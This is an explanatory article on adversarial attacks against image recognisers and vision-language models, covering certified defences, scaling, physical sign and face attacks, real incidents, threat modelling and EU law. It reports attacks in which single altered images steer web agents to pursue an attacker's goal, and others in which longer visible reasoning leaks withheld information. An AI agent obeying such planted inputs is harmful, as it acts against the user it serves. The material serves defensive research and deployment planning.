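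Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, works with networks of any size. To classify a picture, the defender makes thousands of copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common label as the answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network labels a share $p_A$ of noisy copies "cat" and a share $p_B$ with the runner-up, "dog". Then no change shorter than

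$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Length is again the square root of the sum of squared changes. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula comes from calculating the most harm a change of length $r$ could do. Such a change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The worst possible division of the space is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how the network actually divides it. In that worst case, the share of cats falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, and the share of dogs rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The two are equal when $r=R$.

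With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R=0.25\times 2.56\approx 0.64$$

On a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, a change of that length could alter every value by about 0.012, or three brightness steps. Attacks are usually allowed to change every value by up to eight steps, which gives a length of up to 1.74, well outside the guarantee. To extend the guarantee that far with the same noise, the network would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies "cat". More noise would extend the radius if the share of copies given each label stayed the same, but it also obscures the cat, so $p_A$ falls.

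The guarantee doesn't cover changes that are large by this measure, even if people hardly notice them. For example, moving a picture sideways by a pixel or two can change thousands of values. The guarantee also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a smoothed network can be provably consistent about a wrong label. The defender can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Running the network thousands of times per picture is also impractical for many uses. Finally, the proof applies to the network as trained, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger changes the picture by more than $R$.

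Image generators are more useful here than in purification. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used one to remove the added noise before the network classified each copy, which improved the certified results. The guarantee still holds because the formula applies to any classifier, including one with a generator in front. However, software for proving robustness can itself be faulty. Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs.

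### Larger networks and more data

If better loss functions add little, scale might explain the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10. RobustBench contains a fairly clean comparison from 2021, in which one team trained three networks of different sizes, each with the help of 100 million computer-generated pictures. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for the smallest, 63.38% for the middle one and 66.10% for the largest. The generated pictures matter too, since networks of the smallest size reach only about 50% without them.

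Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with formulas. For perfect-quality pictures, one of these is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures, and the fit determines the other constants. The first two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and training data. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. By correcting this, the team matched the previous record with 20% less computing, then set the current record with more.

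The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the record model, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

The team then asked whether 90% might be the best anyone can do. Three of its members looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record model had got wrong. Assuming they would get all the others right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. In 727 of the pictures, including one of a horse, the attack seemed to have removed the original object or drawn a different one, so the "correct" label no longer fitted. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%.

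Some of the gap between networks and people therefore comes from a flawed test. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on robust networks also influence people. But the match between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence. The forecast extends the fitted curve far beyond any experiment, and the curve covers only one family of network designs on one collection of tiny images. The human figure comes from three researchers judging images built to fool a single network, and a different network would have produced different images. The study provides good evidence that current methods scale too slowly, but weaker evidence for a ceiling at 90%.

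Scale has also helped on larger photographs. Zaremba and colleagues describe AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network with about a billion weights on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 83.9% clean accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. These results suggest that the CIFAR-10 curve is a poor guide to how much robustness can still improve on other datasets.

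### Large models without adversarial training

Scaling up ordinary training is a separate question. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on Attack-Bard, 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Those researchers had created the changes using public models, so these are transfer attacks. Each model chose a label from a list, first directly and then after reasoning step by step.

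| Model | Adversarial training | Original: direct | Original: reasoning | Attacked: direct | Attacked: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Encoder, 2/255 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Encoder and full model, 8/255 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
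| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models lost more than half of their accuracy when they answered directly, while Delta2-LLaVA lost none. The large models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the large models were about as accurate as the others on the original photographs but lost much more accuracy, so their size did not protect them.

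The transfer attacks of August 2026 also succeeded against newer commercial models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on the vision encoder alone. The attack needs no gradient through the language model, so a bigger language model may not help much.

### More computation at the time of use

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI used extra computing when the model answers instead of when it trains, letting o1 models reason for longer and measuring how often attacks succeeded. On text tasks with unambiguous rules, such as doing a sum while ignoring planted instructions, longer reasoning often reduced the attacks' success rate almost to zero, without adversarial training for the task. It also made the models better at the tasks, whereas adversarial training usually makes them worse.

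The gains on images were much smaller. Attack-Bard images fooled a version of o1 that accepts images 46% of the time at first and 39% with the most reasoning tested, according to McDonald and colleagues. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so some of the improvement may just be better recognition. The attackers had also made these images for another company's model, and an attack aimed at o1 would presumably have succeeded more often. Yuan and colleagues' later attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked about as well with reasoning as without it.

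McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can partly interpret the attacked image. In their table, reasoning added 9.5 and 11 points on attacked photographs for the two adversarially trained models, but only 0.5 to 6.5 points for the others. The pattern is plausible but less sharp than they suggest, because they count LLaVA's 6.5-point gain as no benefit. That gain misses a strict statistical threshold but would pass the more usual one.

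They also tested attackers who had full access to the weights and altered a picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. To add computation, the researchers put a true description of the picture in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. At a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA.

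This is a real delay, but the set-up is artificial, because a user who could describe the picture correctly wouldn't need the model. The difference in how the successful attacks looked is more interesting. On ordinary LLaVA, the football still looked like a football covered in noise. On Delta2-LLaVA, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube, and with the repeated description it had to make the cube more convincing. Such an attack no longer exploits much of a flaw, because the image resembles a cube.

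When training is limited, the vision encoder seems to be the best part of a model to train. McDonald and colleagues took a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that gained little from reasoning longer about attacked images. After they briefly retrained its vision encoder to give attacked and clean images similar features, longer reasoning helped significantly. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a leading commercial model, and the retraining might make such a model worse at ordinary tasks.

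Some defences use extra computation without retraining the model. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) has the model answer several rephrased versions of a question, along with simpler questions derived from it, and combines the answers. This made several models more robust when answering questions, labelling images and writing captions. It is most likely to work when the attacker has tuned the image to one wording. An attacker who knows about the defence could tune the image to many wordings at once, much as attackers use several surrogate encoders to make an image work against other models.

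Longer reasoning can even make a model less robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning makes open language models more robust when only the final answer matters. But when an attacker can see the intermediate steps, robustness fell steadily as the models reasoned for longer, because each extra step is another chance to reveal something the model should have withheld.

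## What follows for people who deploy recognition systems?

No training method makes a recognition system withstand every attack, so anyone who deploys one has to decide which remaining weaknesses matter and what to do about them. Laboratory results are an imperfect guide because real attackers can seldom edit the pixel values that reach a model. They have to print a sticker, wear a disguise or shine a light, and the trick must work from many distances and angles on a camera they don't control.

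### Road signs

Physical changes to road signs fool many research models. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment where sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror made a model classify it as 80 km/h. An attack called GhostStripe uses LEDs to create stripes that appear in the camera's picture but are invisible to people looking at the sign. Another uses reflective patches that take effect only at night, when headlights hit them.

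*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. Its printed signs consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions, but that doesn't show how other cars would respond.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They drove four recent cars from best-selling US brands past stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers meant to hide the signs from the cars. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, with three drives for each.

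| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two attacks that succeeded were both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and they worked on all three drives. No sticker kept that car from detecting a 25 mph sign. A car from a leading brand can therefore be easier to fool than a research model, but a sticker that works on one car will probably fail on another.

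Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks because the original teams had not published their programs. On research models, their versions did about as well as the originals or better. Three drives are too few to rule out an attack that works only sometimes, since one that succeeds half the time would fail all three drives one time in eight. The cars also moved at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright sun. At normal speed a camera has less time to read a sign, so hiding one might be easier.

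### Cars that remember signs

One likely reason for the weak results is that three of the four cars store the signs they recognise. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to prevent recognition at every moment when the system could otherwise recognise the sign, because the car stores the sign after a single correct reading.

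Suppose there are $k$ such moments, and an attack works at each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{sign hidden})=q^{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted})=1-(1-q)^{k}$$

A car's memory of the signs it has detected protects it against attacks that hide real signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. If the car has ten independent moments to detect a sign, a sticker that works 80% of the time hides the sign on only 11% of drives, while a fake sign that works just 20% of the time fools the car on 89% of drives. Successive video frames look alike, so the moments aren't really independent and the true gap is smaller. Wang and colleagues still found that some published hiding attacks, with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure, fell to 6.6% or less once they took the car's memory into account, even with white-box access.

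### Faces and fingerprints

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face recogniser mistake the wearer for a specific other person. They needed the recogniser's weights to design the patterns, and the glasses worked much better for some pairs of people than for others. Attacks on biometric systems are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) includes early work in which fake fingerprints made a reader identify the wrong person.

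These were demonstrations, but criminals have also beaten face recognition. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, two people in China used stolen identities to get past the face check of a local government's tax system. They turned still photographs into videos of moving faces, then used a modified phone to feed the system those videos instead of live camera footage. From 2018 they used their access to issue false invoices and collected about $77 million.

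The recogniser in this case arguably made no mistake, since the video did show the face of the person whose identity the criminals had stolen. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have accepted it too. The weakness was in the rest of the system, which treated the video as live camera footage.

### Agents and robots

AI agents and robots act on what they recognise, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong action. In 2024 Chen Henry Wu and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks on websites for a user. They got agents to pursue an attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases by altering a single image that covered less than 5% of a page. An attacker could alter a product photo in an online shop in the same way.

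The evidence on robots comes mostly from simulators and collections of recorded images. Li and colleagues describe 14 physical attacks on the vision of robots and vehicles, but list only four as tested on real-world data. Five used a driving simulator or a game engine. The list somewhat understates the physical evidence, because RP2, one of the remaining attacks, has also worked on real signs.

Radanliev, Santos and Maple conclude in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* that no single defence protects every layer of an agent, from perception to action. This is plausible, since an attack on perception and a malicious instruction exploit different weaknesses. But their experiments tested only two standard attacks on ordinary image classifiers, and they describe their assessment of the risks to agents as conceptual.

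### Accidents and recorded attacks

Writers on this subject often mix attacks with accidents. Gupta and Passerone argue that vehicles need robust vision, and cite a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, but nobody attacked either car. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) counts as an attack a 2015 case in which Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas, though the error arose from an ordinary user's photographs. All three cases were natural failures, and training a network to resist small pixel changes might not have prevented any of them.

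Few practitioners in one survey reported clear attacks on machine learning itself. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described a threat specific to machine learning. The other replies were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary security problems.

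Even some of the five reports are doubtful. Two people described image recognition errors that had led self-driving vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third said that job seekers were flooding a recruitment system with applications to find out which did best. In the most detailed report, which involved no technical skill, workers labeling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

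*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found only 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practices.

### Do real attackers use gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers mostly use simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found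 tricks that attackers had known for decades.

Simple methods can also take less effort. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal may care more about hours of work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

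Real systems also have defences that most experiments leave out. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the system delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders can't read such a detector's weights and usually can't query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

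The sceptics have good evidence that gradient attacks are uncommon, but weaker evidence that they don't happen. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they cannot yet prove that such attacks don't happen. Their phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A strong adversarial example can make a network confident in its wrong answer, so the sample would have missed the most successful attacks.

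Few organisations would notice such an attack. If an impostor fools a face recogniser, the log records an ordinary match. Organisations that notice an attack may not report it. Grosse and colleagues complain that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and its system. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a common way to classify AI security incidents, which would at least make reports easier to compare.

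The lack of reports is good evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a few aimed at valuable targets. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each successful attack has a 5% chance of being noticed and published. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance of seeing no report would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 200 attacks, it would be less than 1 in 10,000.

Attackers also don't need to compute gradients if somebody else already has. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo without a computer's help after studying the games of a program trained to exploit it. Similarly, anyone with a printer could copy a sticker that fools the recognition system in a common car.

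*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the kinds of attack researchers study can all occur in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker knows more than a real one would. It therefore makes sense for most deployers to deal with easy attacks first, and to consider sophisticated ones where a single success would be very damaging.

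### Deciding which attackers to plan for

A written threat model helps a deployer avoid spending money on the wrong defence. The criminals in the tax office case wanted access to accounts, and fooling the recogniser was only one way to get it. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend describing the attacker's goal in terms of the whole system, and estimating how much money and labour each route would take. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

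Writing the threat model down lets others find mistakes in it. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners why poisoning or adversarial examples didn't matter to them, the most common reason was that an attacker could not reach the data. That may be a good reason, but in the case of the sabotaged labels the attackers were insiders. Five replies about altered inputs referred to training data instead, which suggests the respondents had misunderstood the attack. Some respondents also reported high concern about an attack that the researchers had invented as an attention check.

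A threat model cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of. Before 2022, a sensible threat model for KataGo would not have mentioned large rings of stones. Deployers need to revise their threat model when researchers publish a new attack method or when the system gets a new use.

### Testing the system as attackers would meet it

Testing the model alone can overstate or understate the danger of an attack. The cars' memory made hidden signs less dangerous than tests of the model had suggested, and fake signs more dangerous. Testing the whole system also covers weaknesses outside the model, such as a careless way of shrinking pictures or a camera feed that a modified phone can replace.

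Tests of the whole system are slow and expensive, so they cover few conditions. Wang and colleagues tested four cars in one kind of weather, at one low speed. A system test may also reveal a failure without showing which part caused it. Tests of the model alone are much faster and can search millions of altered images for weaknesses to check on the real system.

Both kinds of test should look for the worst case and use adaptive attacks, because a defence can defeat a standard attack just by hiding the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Tekeste and colleagues advise testers to report the attack settings and the number of queries allowed, so that others can judge how thorough the test was.

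The tests also need to include changes that an attacker could make in practice. For a face recogniser, these include printed photographs, masks, patterned glasses and replayed video. People who know the field are valuable in designing these tests, as the phishing contest showed.

An adaptive test can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain, since the testers may lack skill or time. It also won't find a backdoor unless they happen to try the trigger or something close to it.

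### Records of data and pretrained parts

A deployer should know where the training data came from, who labelled it, which pretrained encoder the system uses and what has changed since. Hashes and digital signatures reveal files that somebody has swapped or altered. Raff and colleagues criticise one survey of poisoning attacks for overlooking signing, which requires few resources and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

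Such records also save time after an attack. If a public encoder turns out to contain a backdoor, a company with good records can list the affected products the same day.

Records don't reveal data that was poisoned from the start or shortcuts that the model learns. The pneumonia detector's X-rays came from known hospitals and had genuine labels, but the model still learned to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. Deployers who buy a system may have to require these records in the contract, because the supplier otherwise has little reason to provide them.

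### Independent sensors and human checks

A second source of information can catch errors that a system would make with only one. Suppose a camera and a depth sensor each accept 1% of impostors. If their errors are independent, both accept the same impostor once in 10,000 attempts, but the second sensor adds no protection against a disguise that fools both.

Attackers can try to fool two sensors at once. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hid pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras. In another attack, researchers changed the readings of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while keeping them consistent with the camera picture. This attack worked on systems that combine the two sensors' data at different stages of processing. Two copies of the same camera, or two networks built on the same public encoder, are even less independent than a camera and a lidar.

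People make a good second check for adversarial examples, because a change that fools a network usually doesn't fool them. But they are slow, and they get tired when almost everything they inspect is harmless. They also have to see the right cases. If a gate sends only rejected travellers to an officer, the officer never sees the impostors it accepts. Checking a random sample of accepted travellers can catch some of these impostors and lets the operator estimate how many get through.

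Human checks are weak against poisoned data with correct labels. Professional annotators missed most of it in the test that Han and colleagues cite. Human checks also help little when there is no time to act. A driver might correct a car that misreads a speed limit, but perhaps not one that brakes suddenly for a fake sign.

### Retesting after every change

A model's old test results don't necessarily apply after it is retrained. Catastrophic overfitting can destroy a network's robustness without lowering its ordinary accuracy, and KataGo was still vulnerable to new cyclic attacks after retraining. Compressing a model or replacing its encoder can have similar effects, so these changes also call for a new test.

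One participant in Grosse and colleagues' survey described a problem that retesting can catch. A retrained detector did worse than the previous one because a single family of malicious software was too common in the new training data. A badly configured filter had caused the problem, although it looked like poisoning.

A deployer should keep the attacks that worked on earlier versions and rerun them on each new one, since this takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Old attacks don't reveal new weaknesses, so someone also has to devise new attacks for each version. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when its inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Monitoring can catch some of this decline, especially if the deployer saves a sample of inputs and has people label them later.

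### A border gate and a photo app

These safeguards cost money, and some make a system less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide when a more robust model is worth it. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $z$ the rise in the error rate on ordinary inputs, and $b$ the share of attacks that the robust model stops and the ordinary one doesn't. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, the robust model pays off when

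$$p\,b\,c_a>(1-p)\,z\,c_n$$

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is then the better choice when $pA>z$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and $z$ is how much less accurate the robust model is on those inputs. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate on ordinary inputs. The second assumption favours the robust model, since even the best defended image models are much less accurate under attack. Raff and colleagues still recommend against robust models for most companies, unless attacks are frequent or unusually costly.

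A border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo, and an app sorts holiday photos by who is in them. Suppose both make errors on 1% of ordinary inputs, and a robust model would raise this to 3% but stop 70% of the attacks that now succeed. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | Border gate | Photo app |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per day | 20,000 | 100 million |
| Attacks | 1 in 100,000 travellers | None |
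| Cost of an ordinary error | One minute of an officer's time | A tap to move the photo |
| Cost of a successful attack | An impostor enters the country | – |
| Extra errors per day with the robust model | 400 | 2 million |
| Attacks stopped by the robust model | About one a week | None |

The app's developer should keep the ordinary model. Nobody gains by misfiling someone else's holiday photos, and switching models would add 2 million errors a day, which would annoy many users. An undo button and tests on varied photographs are enough for most errors. The developer should still look for rare errors that do far more harm than most, as Google's offensive label did, and block labels that would be insulting if wrong.

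Each day, the robust model at the gate would stop about 0.14 impostors and raise 400 more false alarms. It is therefore worth using if admitting one impostor is at least as bad as raising 2,900 false alarms, or losing about 48 hours of an officer's time. Many border authorities would probably accept that trade-off, even though only one in 100,000 travellers is an impostor.

They may have better options, however. Suppose a depth sensor stops 90% of impostors, mostly those with photographs and masks, and causes only 100 false alarms a day. The sensor is justified if letting in an impostor is at least about 560 times as bad as a false alarm, so it is worth buying first. That leaves far fewer impostors for the robust model to stop. If it stops 70% of those, letting in an impostor would have to be almost 29,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the model.

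Impostors wearing patterned glasses may get past the depth sensor because their faces are real. Requiring travellers to take off their glasses would stop this trick at almost no expense. The gate also needs an officer nearby to notice odd behaviour, random checks on accepted travellers, and new attacks by skilled testers whenever the supplier updates the model.

The conclusion about the app depends on its purpose as well as its error rate. If the company later uses the same model to find banned images in uploads, some users will have a strong reason to fool it, and the company will need a new threat model.

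### What current rules ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) is non-binding guidance that deployers can use as a checklist when writing a threat model or a contract. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. It also describes known defences and their limits. It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or certify any system as safe.

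Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, available on EUR-Lex, creates legal duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are and which metrics were used. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

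The article explicitly requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the law allows for the differences between the gate and the app. It does not set a perturbation budget or a pass mark.

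Article 15 does not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

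Some rules on recognition systems already apply. Emotion recognition has been banned in workplaces and schools since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have had to inform the people concerned.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists two kinds of high-risk use: remote biometric identification, which picks people out of a crowd or a database, and safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. The photo app would not normally qualify. The border gate may not either, even though it faces determined attackers, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Cars mostly fall under separate EU rules for approving vehicles, so Article 15 does not apply directly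 to their sign recognition.

Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. These duties start on the same dates.

The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards are not ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these standards will set out how providers can comply, and regulators will presume that a system meeting them also meets the law. Until the standards appear, providers have to decide for themselves how much testing against attacks is appropriate, and their customers have to ask what testing was done.
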